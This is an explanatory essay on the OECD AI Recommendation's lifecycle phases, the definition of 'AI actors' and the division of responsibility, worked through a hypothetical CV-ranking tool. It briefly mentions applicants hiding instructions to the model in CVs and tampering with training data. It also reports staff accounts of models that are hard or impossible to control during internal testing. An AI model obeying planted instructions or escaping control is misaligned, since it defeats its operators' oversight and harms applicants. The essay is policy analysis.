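# The OECD's AI system lifecycle and "AI actors": definitions, revisions and use in dividing responsibility

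## The OECD Recommendation and the phases of the AI system lifecycle

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a forum where 38 member countries develop common policies. In 2019 its Council adopted a Recommendation on artificial intelligence, the first intergovernmental standard on AI. It consists mainly of ten "AI Principles". Five cover what everyone involved with AI should do to make it trustworthy, and five cover what governments should do nationally and in cooperation with each other. The Recommendation defines a few terms before the principles, and governments rely mainly on two of these to settle who should do what about an AI system, and when. The "AI system lifecycle" is the set of phases from planning a system to retiring it, and "AI actors" are those who play an active role in these phases.

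The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) is not legally binding, unlike the Council's Decisions, which bind every member country that did not abstain. A closing note in the published edition describes a Recommendation as a political commitment that the governments behind it are expected to do their best to fulfil. Companies have made no such commitment; the governments only call on them to follow the principles. Non-members may also adhere to the Recommendation, and the OECD now counts 47 parties that have done so ("Adherents").

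The definitions come from a group of more than 50 experts from governments, industry, civil society, trade unions, the technical community and universities. The OECD says the group met four times, in Paris in September and November 2018, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in January 2019, and in Dubai in February 2019. According to the OECD's list of members, one subgroup dealt with the lifecycle. The group's paper, which the OECD later published, set out the lifecycle's stages. The OECD's digital policy committee drew on the group's work to draft the Recommendation, which the Council adopted on 22 May 2019.

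The Recommendation currently defines an AI system as "a machine-based system" that serves "explicit or implicit objectives" and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". These outputs, which may be predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, can influence physical or virtual environments. Systems vary in how autonomous they are and how much they adapt after deployment. "AI knowledge" covers the skills and resources, such as data, code and know-how, needed to understand and take part in the lifecycle. "Stakeholders" is the widest term. It takes in every person or organisation that has something to do with an AI system or feels its effects, even indirectly, so every AI actor is also a stakeholder.

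### The revisions of 2023 and 2024

The Council has revised the Recommendation twice. On 8 November 2023 it changed only the definition of an AI system. The 2019 definition described a system as working towards "human-defined objectives". The OECD's *What is AI?*, a commentary on the new wording, explains that this was too narrow because the training data can also contain objectives, as when a language model learns to imitate human writing, and the engineers may not know what they are. The Council also added "content" to the outputs, to make clear that the Recommendation covers generative AI, and a mention of adaptiveness, because some systems continue to change after release.

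The revision of 3 May 2024 went much further. The Council added passages on disinformation, misuse and the environment to the principles, and moved the text on risk management to the principle on accountability. It also revised the definition of the lifecycle and added the words "including managing risks" to the definition of "AI knowledge". It left the definition of AI actors unchanged, which the OECD (2024) had judged "still fit for purpose" in the five-year review behind the revision. But AI actors are defined as people and organisations with an active role in the lifecycle, so a change to the lifecycle can change who counts as an actor.

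### Four phases become seven

The lifecycle of 2019 had two levels, with three steps inside the first of its four phases. The lifecycle of 2024 has one.

| 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|
| 1. Design, data and models: (a) planning and design | 1. Plan and design |
| (b) data collection and processing | 2. Collect and process data |
| (c) model building | 3. Build model(s) and/or adapt existing model(s) to specific tasks |
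| 2. Verification and validation | 4. Test, evaluate, verify and validate |
| 3. Deployment | 5. Make available for use/deploy |
| 4. Operation and monitoring | 6. Operate and monitor |
| No phase, only a decision to retire the system | 7. Retire/decommission |

In both versions, the phases "often take place in an iterative manner and are not necessarily sequential", and the decision to retire a system may come at any point while it is in operation.

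The Council named the phases without defining each one, so their content has to come from ordinary engineering practice and from the Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI, voluntary advice to companies that two OECD committees approved on 26 January 2026. (Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* gives the publication date as 19 February.) In a hypothetical case, a small firm takes a language model that another company has trained, adapts it into a tool that ranks job applicants, and sells the tool to an employer. The Guidance includes CV-sorting software among the uses that leading frameworks treat as potentially high-risk (OECD, 2026).

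Planning starts from a need and some constraints. The employer receives more applications than its recruiters can read, and the law limits what anyone may do with personal data. The firm writes a specification that sets out what the tool should estimate, whether it will rank people or reject them outright, and what a recruiter must check by hand. The choice of what to estimate matters a good deal, because estimating who would do the job well is different from estimating whom the employer would have hired in the past, even if both produce a list of names.

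In the second phase, the firm works with old applications, job descriptions and records of who got the job. It removes data it isn't allowed to use, corrects mistakes and looks for groups of applicants who barely appear. The OECD advises companies to review their data for incorrect labels and poor representativeness, and to take account of "data poisoning", in which someone tampers with training data to change how a model behaves. At the end of the phase, the firm has one dataset for adapting the model and another for testing it. Another company gathered the data behind the original language model, and the small firm may never see them.

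The firm next adapts the model, which the OECD explains as the "core component" a system uses to get from inputs to outputs. The Recommendation uses the word "model" but doesn't define it. The firm fine-tunes the existing model, which means continuing its training on the firm's own examples, until it returns a usable score for a CV and a job description. The firm still has to build software that reads the files and shows the recruiter a list before it has a product an employer could buy. Fine-tuning can also give the model implicit objectives. If the examples are past hiring decisions, the model learns to imitate those decisions, whatever the reasons for them were.

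The firm tests the tool on applications it did not use to build the model. Engineers usually use "verify" for checking that a product meets its specification and "validate" for checking that it serves its purpose, but the Council listed four verbs together without distinguishing them. The Guidance advises reviewing how the tests were designed, whether they measure the right thing, and whether the measuring tools have themselves passed a test. The firm checks whether applicants with high scores do the job well, whether equally qualified men and women score the same, and whether an applicant can rank higher by hiding instructions to the model in the CV. It then records the results and known weaknesses, and decides whether to release the tool or go back a phase or two.

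In a note to the Guidance, the OECD explains that to deploy a system, under the AI Principles, means to make it available for use. The firm therefore deploys the tested tool by selling it to the employer. (Under the EU's AI Act, the "deployer" is whoever uses the system, here the employer.) The firm could deploy the tool in stages, starting with a single vacancy.

Once the tool is in operation, it ranks real applications, and the rankings decide who gets an interview. Monitoring yields logs, complaints and performance figures that people can use to check whether the tool still works. One possible problem is "drift", a growing gap between the conditions in which a model was trained and those in which it is used. For example, if applicants begin to write their CVs with chatbots, the scores slowly lose their meaning even though nobody has changed the model.

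Retirement begins with the decision to stop using the tool. The firm withdraws it, the employer moves its open vacancies to another procedure, and somebody has to decide which applicant data to delete and which records to keep. A rejected applicant who wants to challenge last month's ranking will need those records. Only an archive should remain at the end. The OECD wants companies' internal processes to include one for "decommissioning and phasing out AI systems safely".

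### "Substantively the same but clearer"

Paragraphs 23 and 24 of the report that the Council received in spring 2024 briefly explain the rewrite. The OECD found the old definition "still accurate and relevant", but its own 2022 classification framework and later work on risk already used a single-level list, as did the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's risk framework. The OECD considered this list "substantively the same but clearer". It added that the definition would benefit from simplification "to ensure accuracy", although it had just called the definition accurate. More likely, the OECD wanted to bring the official text into line with the shorter list that people were already using.

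The OECD's claim holds for most of the list. The three steps inside the first phase of 2019 became separate phases with much the same content. The revision added testing and evaluation to verification and validation, where most people would already have expected them. A company that trains its own model and sells it as part of a product has the same position under either text, at least until it wants to retire the system.

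The firm with the ranking tool is harder to place. In 2019 the only step that covered its main work was "model building". Fine-tuning produces a new version of a model, so it can reasonably be called building. But many firms leave the model unchanged and write detailed instructions that it receives along with each CV. These firms have not built a model. They have probably adapted one "to specific tasks" in the ordinary sense of the words, but the Council did not specify whether the model itself has to change.

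The new wording changes little even for a firm that only writes instructions. Such a firm also plans, tests and sells a tool, so it already had a part in the 2019 lifecycle. The wording matters more to a contractor who only does the adapting, because the lifecycle now has a phase for that work. The OECD is cautious, writing in the Guidance that companies that modify and re-deploy existing models for their own purposes "could" belong to the group that is active in the lifecycle.

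Retirement is the stronger counter-example. In 2019, the decision to retire a system fell within operation and monitoring, but no phase covered the work that followed. This matters because in both versions the Council asks AI actors to manage risk in "each phase of the AI system lifecycle". On a literal reading, the 2019 request did not cover deleting the applicants' data or moving the employer off the tool after operation ended, unless "operation" was stretched to include winding down. Since 2024, a retirement phase has covered both tasks. In the same revision, the Council added that people should be able to decommission a system safely if it risks causing undue harm, so the new phase looks deliberate.

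The OECD does not always include retirement when it lists the phases. In the main text of the 2026 Guidance, the list ends at operation and monitoring, and all seven phases appear only in an endnote.

The OECD did not discuss one other difference in those two paragraphs. The lifecycle now "typically" involves phases that "include" the seven, whereas the 2019 list had no such hedges. A system that skips a phase, or needs one that isn't listed, therefore still has a lifecycle. "Substantively the same" is a fair description of how engineers work, but it understates the change in what people should do under the Recommendation, mainly because retirement was added.

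### A system that changes every week

Suppose the firm retrains its ranking model each week on the employer's latest hiring decisions. While the tool is in operation, it also goes through data collection, adaptation and deployment every week. A careful firm would test it each time as well. The definition allows for this, since the phases may repeat and need not follow in order.

The OECD points out that adaptation after release may invalidate the assurances people had about a system's safety and performance when it was deployed. Assurances would have to cover all future versions and any data they might encounter, which the OECD considers much harder than providing them for a system that doesn't change. With the ranking tool, for example, the employer's decisions this week depend partly on the list the tool produced last week, so a slight early preference for one kind of applicant can reinforce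 itself, and a test before the sale could easily miss this.

The weekly update fits the definition better as a short new pass through the phases from data collection to deployment than as maintenance under "operate and monitor". Adapting an existing model is a phase of its own, and the definition does not limit it to the time before a sale. Treating the update as a new pass is also safer, because each version then needs a test before it reaches any applicants. The OECD proposes a similar partial remedy, which is to build automated tests into the updating process so that bias does not creep into a system previously certified as fair.

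The Guidance gives this view limited support. The OECD lists updating and fine-tuning after release, based on monitoring and assessment, among the measures for "responsible deployment", but that item doesn't call for testing each new version. The explicit call for "extensive testing and validation" concerns systems that a company has suspended and wants to bring back.

The phases also do not specify how large a change must be before a system has to go through them again. The firm surely need not repeat them all to correct a misspelt job title, but surely should if it replaces the underlying language model with another supplier's. For changes in between, the OECD advises companies to review their risks "when significant changes occur" and gives examples such as a new product or a new country, but companies must judge for themselves what else is significant. The definition also does not settle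 when a changed system becomes a new one. If the firm swaps the language model, it could be said to have updated its tool, or to have retired it and deployed another.

### Use before release

The fifth phase is "make available for use/deploy", but this name doesn't specify to whom the system is made available. The distinction matters because developers can use a model inside the company before any customer has access to it.

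Recent events make that question more relevant. On 24 November 2026, Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios on the mood at two of the leading AI developers, drawing on more than two dozen sources. According to a summary by Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question Whether Their Most Powerful AI Models*, staff are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, offer narrower products with limited outside access, or stop training more powerful models. Under the internal-only option, people might use a very capable model every day without it ever being released to customers.

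If "use" includes use by the developer's own staff, a model used only internally is deployed as soon as staff can use it, and the operation and monitoring phase begins. If deployment means release to outsiders, the model stays in development permanently, and the last three of the seven phases never start. The 2026 Guidance favours this narrower reading, because it places internal use before deployment. It advises companies to consider risks "at the pre-deployment stage and development stage", and gives model theft and "misuse from internal use" as examples.

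The plain wording of the Recommendation supports the wider reading better. If the firm tries its ranking tool on its own vacancies before selling it, a candidate with a low score can miss an interview even if the firm never finds a customer. It therefore seems strained to call this use only a test.

Much of the Recommendation applies whether or not a system has been released. The Council wants risk management in every phase, and it wants systems to be safe "throughout their entire lifecycle". Several pieces of advice in the Guidance also suit a model that is never released. The Guidance advises companies to watch for insider threats and secure the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model, so anyone who copies them has the model). It also suggests that a developer that doubts whether it can train a safe model at the planned scale could train a smaller one first.

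The two readings differ on monitoring, because the Council paired it with operation. A developer that regards internal use as operation has to keep watching what the model does in daily work, while one that regards it as testing can stop after reviewing the test results.

The Guidance's phrase "misuse from internal use" also does not cover, on either reading, the risk that the model itself cannot be controlled. The phrase suggests an employee using a model for harmful ends, whereas the sources in Faisal's summary describe models that are difficult, and in some cases impossible, to contain or control even during internal testing. The nearest provision, from 2024, says there should be mechanisms to override, repair or safely decommission systems that "exhibit undesired behaviour". It applies both before and after release, but it helps only while someone can still override the system.

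## Who counts as an AI actor

The Recommendation defines AI actors in a single sentence, as all those with an "active role" in the lifecycle, among them "organisations and individuals that deploy or operate AI". The definition matters because three of the five principles for trustworthy AI address AI actors by name: those on human rights and fairness, on transparency, and on accountability. The principle on well-being addresses all stakeholders, and the one on safety describes what systems should be like without naming anyone. The OECD Council considers all five principles relevant to every stakeholder, but it calls only on governments and AI actors to implement them.

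### The definition word by word

The Council does not explain "active role". It must mean more than being "involved in" an AI system, since that only makes someone a stakeholder. The most natural reading is that an actor does some of the work in a phase or decides how others do it. On this reading, a manager who approves the ranking tool's specification is an actor even if they write no code, but the landlord of the firm's office is not.

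A person or organisation needs a role in only one phase of the lifecycle to count as an AI actor. The OECD's *Framework for the Classification of AI Systems* (2022) refers to an active role "throughout" the lifecycle, which would exclude almost everybody if it meant every stage. But the paper also assigns different actors to different stages, so the OECD almost certainly did not mean "throughout" literally.

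"Organisations and individuals" covers companies, universities, public authorities and even volunteers who work on open-source software. It covers both a company and its employees, and the Council does not say how they should divide the task. The definition mentions those who "deploy or operate AI" only as examples, but their inclusion means that an organisation can be an AI actor without having built any AI.

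In the accountability principle, as revised in 2024, the Council wants AI actors to cooperate with "suppliers of AI knowledge and AI resources, AI system users, and other stakeholders". Supplying or using AI therefore apparently does not by itself make anyone an AI actor. The groups can overlap, however, because AI knowledge includes data and models, and a company that prepares data or builds a model for someone else is doing the work of a lifecycle phase. The Council defines neither "users" nor "AI resources". "Resources" presumably adds things like computing power and money.

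### Kinds of actor in the 2022 framework

The classification framework names the roles. The OECD developed it with more than 60 experts so that policymakers could describe an AI system along five "dimensions" and see which policy questions the system raises. Each dimension is linked to certain activities and the people who carry them out.

| Dimension | What it describes | Activity or lifecycle stage | Actors |
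|---|---|---|---|
| People & Planet | The people who use the system or feel its effects | Using the system or feeling its effects | End-users and other stakeholders |
| Economic Context | The sector, business function and scale of use | Plan and design; operate and monitor | System operators |
| Data & Input | The data and expert knowledge that go into the system | Collect and process data | Data collectors and processors |
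| AI Model | How people build and use the model | Build and use the model; verify and validate | Developers and modellers |
| Task & Output | What the system does and what actions follow | Deploy | System integrators |

The OECD calls these actors illustrative, so the table is not a complete list. It refers to "AI actors" in four of the dimensions but only to "actors" under People & Planet. This fits the Recommendation, under which using a system or being harmed by its results does not by itself make someone an AI actor.

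Some of the pairings fit the ranking tool poorly. In them, system operators both plan and run a system, but here the firm plans the tool and the employer may run it. Developers verify their own models, which leaves no obvious place for an independent tester. Such a tester would still be an AI actor under the Recommendation, because testing is a phase of the lifecycle.

The framework is more helpful on users. The OECD describes them as people who use a system for a specific purpose and do not usually operate it. In its example of a credit-scoring system, the users are bank employees, and those affected are consumers and the financial regulator. The OECD does not classify the bank, but a bank that runs such a system for its staff looks like an operator. Similarly, a recruiter who reads the ranked list is a user, while the employer could be an operator.

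### The three groups of the 2026 Guidance

The OECD's Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises recommend that companies carry out due diligence, which means finding, preventing, reducing and accounting for the harm connected with their activities and business relationships. The 2026 Guidance, which the OECD released at the India AI Impact Summit, applies this process to AI. All OECD members, 17 partner governments and the EU back it, according to *The OECD's new responsible AI guidance*, an introduction for businesses.

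The Guidance is for the whole value chain, including many companies that take no part in the lifecycle itself. The OECD sorts them by activity:

- **Suppliers of AI inputs** provide data, annotation (the labelling of data for training), code for others to use, or ways of measuring performance. The group also includes investors, cloud companies, app stores and chip makers.
- **Enterprises active in the lifecycle** plan systems, build or adapt models, test them, deploy them, operate them "for customers" or monitor them.
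- **Users** employ AI in their own operations, products and services. They include banks, manufacturers and shops that have nothing else to do with AI.

In endnote 3, the OECD connects the groups with the Recommendation by writing that the AI Principles refer to "enterprises in the AI system lifecycle" as AI actors. It uses the same phrase to label the middle group when it sorts its practical advice. Taken together, the note and the label mean that only the middle group counts as AI actors. This is narrower than the Recommendation's definition, and not only because the Guidance is written for companies and so leaves out individuals.

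The next table applies both texts to the people and companies involved with the ranking tool. The middle column is an interpretation, since the OECD has not ruled on these cases.

| Who | AI actor under the Recommendation? | Group in the Guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Company that labels training data | Yes | Suppliers |
| Cloud host | Not through hosting alone | Suppliers |
| Investor | Not through funding alone | Suppliers |
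| Developer that publishes model weights | Yes | Active in the lifecycle |
| Firm that adapts the model | Yes | Active in the lifecycle |
| Employer | Yes, if it runs the tool itself | Users |
| Rejected applicant | No | None |

**The data annotator.** Collecting and processing data is a phase of the lifecycle, and the 2022 framework lists labelling among the tasks of AI actors. Yet the Guidance assigns data provision, annotation and dataset creation to the suppliers, and does not list data collection among the middle group's activities. The OECD seems to have sorted companies by their position in the value chain. A developer that labels its own data belongs to the middle group because it builds models, while a company that sells labels to others is a supplier. This difference does not matter under the Recommendation, so the labelling company is an AI actor by its definition.

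The workers who do the labelling are harder to classify. In a set of commentaries on AI definitions with Walker and colleagues, Christine Custis, a computer scientist who has served on an OECD expert group, criticises the lifecycle definition for leaving out data labellers and mineral extractors. She has a point that labellers are easily overlooked, although the definition names no occupations at all. Someone who labels images for a few cents each has an active role in a phase of the lifecycle, and is therefore literally an AI actor. The same person may also need protection, since the OECD warns in its introduction to the Guidance of low wages, long hours and distress from harmful content. It would be odd to hold this worker accountable for the ranking tool, and the Council avoids that by tying accountability to actors' roles and the context.

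**The employer.** The employer in the example bought the tool and ranks real applicants with it. The Guidance counts it as a user rather than an operator, because it uses AI in its own operations and the Guidance's middle group operates systems "for customers". How the tool is run should matter more than the label. If the firm runs the tool as an online service and the employer's recruiters only log in, the firm operates it and the employer uses it. If the employer installs the tool on its own computers, chooses the cut-off score and watches for errors, it plays an active role in operation and monitoring, so the Recommendation covers it even though the Guidance classes it as a user.

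The OECD anticipated such problems. It describes roles in the value chain as "non-linear and overlapping" and the groups as "not rigid nor exclusive", and says that a company may belong to several. This helps to classify a company with several activities, such as a chip maker that also trains models, but is less help with the labelling company, whose status depends on whether its only activity counts as part of the lifecycle. The answer matters little within the Guidance, because the OECD expects due diligence from all three groups. It matters more to a government that wants to use the term "AI actor" in its own rule, because note 3 and the Recommendation would give it different sets of companies.

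Even OECD Watch, a network of civil society organisations that commented on the text before publication, draws the line differently. Its *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* describes all three groups as companies in the "AI life-cycle". This is probably just loose wording, but combined with note 3 it would make every bank that uses a chatbot an AI actor.

A cloud company rents out the computers on which the tool runs, and an investor pays for the tool's development. Both support the work without doing it, so "suppliers of AI resources" describes them better than "AI actors". But a cloud company that also monitors the tool's performance for the firm is an AI actor, because it takes part in a phase of the lifecycle. The same is arguably true of an investor who sits on the firm's board and helps decide what the tool should estimate.

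A developer that publishes a model's weights for anyone to download is an AI actor even if it never sells a product, because it has built a model. The Guidance also counts distributing open-source software as deployment but contributing to open-source libraries as supply, so a company that releases a finished system and a programmer who adds code to a shared library fall into different groups. The firm that adapts the published model is the easiest case, because adapting a model is now a named phase of the lifecycle.

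**The rejected applicant** is not an AI actor. The applicant neither builds nor runs the tool and may not know it exists. Applicants supply data when they send in a CV, but the firm or the employer collects and processes it. Even an applicant who hides instructions to the model in the CV is interfering with the system from outside. The case is less clear if the firm invites former applicants to help check the training data. The OECD recommends involving stakeholders in product design, dataset curation and testing, but does not say whether those who accept become AI actors. Someone who only gives an opinion probably does not, but someone who decides which records stay in the dataset might.

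### Where the model ends and the system begins

The developer of the language model and the firm are both AI actors, but this does not determine which of them is responsible for a given fault. That can depend on whether the firm changed the model or only the system around it, and the Recommendation does not define the boundary between the two. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, examined how others have defined it. They searched three academic databases for papers from 2012 onwards, screened 896 records and included 37 studies. They also manually reviewed more than 80 regulatory, standards, technical and policy documents. In total, they counted 83 definitions of "AI system" and related terms, but only 43 of "AI model" and related terms.

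They found that most definitions in regulations and standards derive from OECD texts, which borrow from a well-known textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, for example, states that it adapted its definition of an AI system from the 2019 Recommendation and an international standard. The EU adopted much of the OECD's revised wording, which the OECD had written with the EU's plans in mind. The OECD reports that the EU, US, Southeast Asian and Council of Europe texts adopt its definition, refer to it or differ from it only slightly.

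This is good evidence for "AI system" but weaker evidence for "AI model", because the international standard's definition of a model comes from older international standards. Sun and colleagues also concede that their sources lean towards Europe and the OECD countries, so they were more likely to find OECD influence.

Sun and colleagues' main criticism is that the OECD "compounded rather than resolved" the ambiguity about what a model is. In 2019 the OECD's expert group described a model as a representation of a system's environment, and used a separate term, "operational logic", for whatever turns input into output. In 2022 the OECD replaced "operational logic" with "AI model" in the diagram, but still defined a model as a representation. A 2024 memorandum described a model as a core component that produces outputs, and elsewhere as a representation, an input-output function or a picture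 of how the environment changes.

The criticism is fair for 2022. A language model that scores CVs turns text into a number, and it is not obvious what part of the outside world it represents, so readers who rely on the definition will get a different answer from those who rely on the diagram. The criticism goes too far for 2024. The later descriptions are untidy, but most of them are compatible, since a program that predicts changes in the environment is one kind of input-output function. The OECD also admits in the memorandum that people interpret the word differently. Sun and colleagues "largely adopted" their general definitions from the memorandum, which suggests that it did more than add confusion.

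The AI researcher Margaret Mitchell gives the complaint some independent support. In the collection by Custis and colleagues, she criticises the 2023 definition of an AI system for using machine-learning terms confusingly, but her objection concerns the wording of that definition, not the boundary between systems and models. Sun and colleagues also attribute the 2019 terms to the Recommendation, although the definitions they quote come from the expert group's paper, so the complaint applies less to the Recommendation itself than they imply.

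For today's neural networks, Sun and colleagues propose that a model consists of its trained parameters and its architecture, meaning the exact computations that use those parameters. A system consists of one or more models, an interface for inputs and outputs, and the configuration that connects these parts. The language model's weights are therefore part of the model, as is a small trained add-on that adjusts them. The firm's standing instructions for the model and the database of job descriptions that the tool uses are part of the system. The classification of filters that block unwanted output is less clear. Sun and colleagues treat them as parts of the system in one passage but allow in another that a filter with trained parameters may be part of a model.

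If the firm fine-tunes the language model on past hiring decisions, it changes the model, whereas writing instructions changes the system but not the model. The firm is an AI actor either way, but under laws with separate duties for models and systems, such as the EU's AI Act, only fine-tuning could make it responsible for a new model. The firm can quickly fix faults in its own instructions, but it may need the model developer's help if the problem lies in the original training data.

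In September 2025, a Shanghai court ruled on one such dispute, convicting the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app built on another company's language model, of producing obscene material for profit. The defendants argued that the model was already capable of sexual content. The court instead looked at what the developers had added, including the instructions to the model, the safety settings and the design of the conversations. It evidently reached its conclusion without the definitions of Sun and colleagues, who say these would lead to the same result and would mainly make the analysis clearer.

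The boundary shows which part someone changed, but not how much effect the change had. A little fine-tuning can remove a model's safeguards, while AlienChat's developers changed their chatbot's behaviour considerably without changing the model. A rule that imposed heavy duties only for changes to the model would miss cases like theirs. The boundary also doesn't show whether a change was large enough to create a new model, a question Sun and colleagues leave open. They accept that companies may divide the work differently by contract, as long as an identifiable party bears each obligation.

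## How responsibilities are divided among AI actors

The OECD Council's five principles for trustworthy AI, numbered 1.1 to 1.5, set out what governments want from AI actors. The Council calls on all AI actors to implement all five "according to their respective roles", but the principles differ in whom they address and in the exceptions they allow.

| Principle | Addressed to | What the Council wants | Qualifiers |
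|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Well-being and sustainability | Stakeholders | Pursuit of benefits for people and the planet | None |
| 1.2 Human rights and fairness | AI actors | Respect for rights and the rule of law; safeguards such as human oversight | For safeguards: context, state of the art |
| 1.3 Transparency | AI actors | Information that lets people understand a system, know when they are dealing with one, and challenge its output | Context, state of the art; for explanations, "where feasible and useful" |
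| 1.4 Safety and security | Nobody by name | Systems that work properly and pose no unreasonable risk; ways to override, repair or retire them | For these mechanisms: "as appropriate" |
| 1.5 Accountability | AI actors | Answering for proper functioning and for the other principles; record-keeping; risk management | Roles, context, state of the art; for risk management, ability to act |

Stakeholders include everyone an AI system affects, so Principle 1.1 applies even to the job applicant the ranking tool rejects. This broad scope causes no problem, because the Council doesn't ask stakeholders to do anything in particular.

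In Principle 1.2, the qualifiers apply only to the safeguards. An employer can cite its context to justify choosing one safeguard over another, but not to justify discrimination. Since 2024 the safeguards should also address misuse and uses outside the intended purpose. The firm that sells the ranking tool should therefore anticipate that an employer might use it to choose whom to dismiss.

The OECD Council's 2019 transparency principle called for people adversely affected by an AI system to be able to challenge the outcome using plain information about the factors and logic behind it. The 2024 revision extends plain information to everyone the system affects, but only "where feasible and useful". That exception doesn't apply to the information that adversely affected people should receive to challenge an outcome, but the Council no longer specifies what this information should contain.

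Principle 1.4 doesn't specify who should build the mechanisms for overriding a system or who should use them. For the ranking tool, this could be the firm or the employer, depending on who runs it. Principle 1.5 makes AI actors accountable for "the respect of the above principles", which include 1.4. Some AI actor is therefore accountable if an override mechanism is missing, but the Recommendation doesn't specify which actor.

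### What the qualifiers excuse

The Council defines none of its qualifiers, so they have to be read in their ordinary sense. "Roles" limits an actor's responsibility to its own part of the work, so the company that labelled the CVs need not monitor the finished tool. "Context" lets the effort vary with the stakes, so a system that recommends songs needs less oversight than one that ranks job applicants.

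The phrase "state of the art" excuses AI actors from responsibility for faults that nobody yet knows how to find or prevent. For example, engineers can't fully explain why a large language model scores one CV higher than another, and the Council doesn't ask the firm for a better explanation than the field can provide. As methods improve, the phrase excuses fewer faults, so a firm that still tests for bias with 2019 methods can't rely on it in 2026.

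The phrase "ability to act" appears only in the passage on risk management. Under it, an employer without access to the model's weights isn't responsible for retraining the model. The employer should still act, since it can stop using the tool or report the problem.

The qualifiers do not include cost or company size. A small firm that can't afford extensive tests would have to present its limited budget as a matter of context or ability to act.

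### The 2024 change to accountability

Until 2024, Principle 1.5 was a single sentence that made AI actors accountable for the proper functioning of AI systems and for respecting the other principles. Principle 1.4, on safety, contained two more specific requests. One was traceability, which means keeping records of datasets, processes and decisions so that people can later analyse what a system did and answer questions about it. The other was systematic risk management in each phase of the lifecycle.

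The Council moved both to Principle 1.5. It also added that AI actors should "adopt responsible business conduct", the OECD's term for the standards in its Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises. Such conduct includes cooperating, "as appropriate", with other AI actors, suppliers, users and other stakeholders.

The OECD explained in the report that the Council received that spring (paragraph 49) that work on accountability had shown that traceability and risk management apply to all five principles and all phases, so they did not belong under safety alone. Paragraph 53 describes accountability as the expectation that organisations and individuals will ensure that the systems they design, develop, operate or deploy work properly, and will show this through their actions and decisions. They are also expected to act to get a better outcome in future if something goes wrong.

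As background, paragraphs 54 and 55 describe rising demand for ways to document AI decisions, a self-assessment checklist developed by Korea, and a supervisory agency set up by Spain. On business conduct, the OECD argued in paragraph 56 that as AI spreads through the economy, AI actors will increasingly have to cooperate with others upstream and downstream, such as hardware providers, investors, rights holders and research institutions. In paragraph 57 it proposed narrowing "bias" to "harmful" bias and naming intellectual property and labour rights among the risks. Paragraph 58 combines these proposals, which the Council adopted.

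The move makes sense, since a record of the training data is as useful for investigating discrimination as for investigating a safety failure. But it changed less than the OECD's reasoning suggests, because the 2019 passage on risk management already mentioned privacy and bias. It also had the side effect, which the OECD did not mention, that Principle 1.4 no longer names anyone, because the two passages were the only ones in it that named AI actors.

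### Should responsibility follow role?

The Council divides responsibility by role without arguing for it. The argument it seems to rely on has four premises:

1. The harm an AI system does usually goes back to decisions someone made in a particular phase, such as the choice of training data.
2. Whoever does the work of a phase knows most about its risks and is best placed to reduce them.
3. It is unfair and pointless to hold people responsible for what they could neither know nor change.
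4. Someone is at work in every phase, so every risk has an owner.

It would follow that each AI actor should answer for the risks of its own phases.

Lawyers may object to the third premise, because under strict product liability a manufacturer can owe compensation without being at fault. The second premise causes more trouble in practice, since the actor who can see a fault is often not the one who can fix it. Suppose the employer notices that the ranking tool puts applicants with career breaks at the bottom of the list. The employer can't retrain the model, and the firm that can may never see the employer's applicants. If the preference comes from the original language model, only that model's developer can remove it at the source, and the developer may never have heard of the employer. The fourth premise can also fail, for example if a developer publishes a model's weights and nobody monitors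 what happens next.

The clause on cooperation helps with the first problem because it gives the firm a reason to set up a channel for complaints from employers and to pass on what it can't fix. Traceability also helps, because good records make it easier to find out where the preference came from. But the Council addresses the clause to AI actors and includes an employer that merely uses the tool only as someone to cooperate with, even though the employer may be the only one to see the fault. The words "as appropriate" also leave open when cooperation should start, who should initiate it and what information the companies should share. The clause is therefore useful mainly when the companies already want to solve the problem.

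The Recommendation doesn't contain a table that matches phases with actors and duties. The OECD's 2022 classification framework pairs actors with phases but doesn't assign them duties. The explanatory memorandum on the updated definition of an AI system (OECD, 2024) doesn't address liability. Governments therefore have to assign most of the duties. The law firm White & Case concludes in its regulatory tracker *AI Watch* that whether and how far AI actors must comply with the principles depends on how each Adherent implements them.

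### The six steps and the involvement test

The 2026 Guidance fills part of the gap for companies. The OECD applies its general process for due diligence, which has six steps:

1. Build responsible business conduct into policies and management.
2. Identify and assess actual and potential harm.
3. Stop, prevent and reduce it.
4. Track the results.
5. Tell the public and those affected what the company has done.
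6. Provide or cooperate in a remedy where appropriate.

The steps run in parallel and repeat. A company that can't deal with every harm at once should start with the most significant, judged by likelihood and severity. Severity depends on how grave the harm is, how many people it reaches and how fully it can be undone. The OECD expects less elaborate processes from small companies and describes due diligence as "a standard of improvement", not perfection. It adds that "one enterprise's responsibility should not be shifted to others".

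The second step includes a test of whether the company caused a harm, contributed to it or is directly linked to it. The OECD defines contribution and direct linkage, but the Guidance explains causing only through an example.

| Involvement | When it applies | What the OECD expects |
|---|---|---|
| Causing | The company's own activities bring about the harm | Stop or prevent the harm and remedy what has already happened |
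| Contributing | Its activities cause the harm in combination with others', or cause, facilitate or incentivise another party to do so; the contribution must be substantial | Stop or prevent its contribution, remedy its share, and use leverage to reduce the remaining risk |
| Directly linked | A business relationship connects the harm to the company's products, services or operations | Use leverage so that the business partner prevents or reduces the harm |

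Leverage is the ability to get another company to change what it does. The OECD suggests writing expectations into contracts and tying future orders to improvement. After a sale, a supplier can still restrict updates, customer support or access to its servers. A company with too little leverage should try to build more, for instance by working with others in its industry as far as competition law permits. Ending the relationship is a last resort. A company that is only linked to a harm need not provide the remedy itself, but it should press its partner to do so.

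Under this test, a company's responsibility depends on its connection to a particular harm, whatever its role in the lifecycle. For example, a user can cause a harm to which the developer may only be linked. The test also better addresses the case of an employer that sees a fault but can't fix it, because the employer should use its leverage on the firm that can.

A small firm has little influence over companies further up the chain, such as the developer of a leading language model. The OECD concedes that a few developers of general-purpose AI and chip makers may be "difficult or impossible to disengage from". In such cases it advises companies to record the situation internally, keep monitoring the partner and revisit their decision later.

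### Three scenarios

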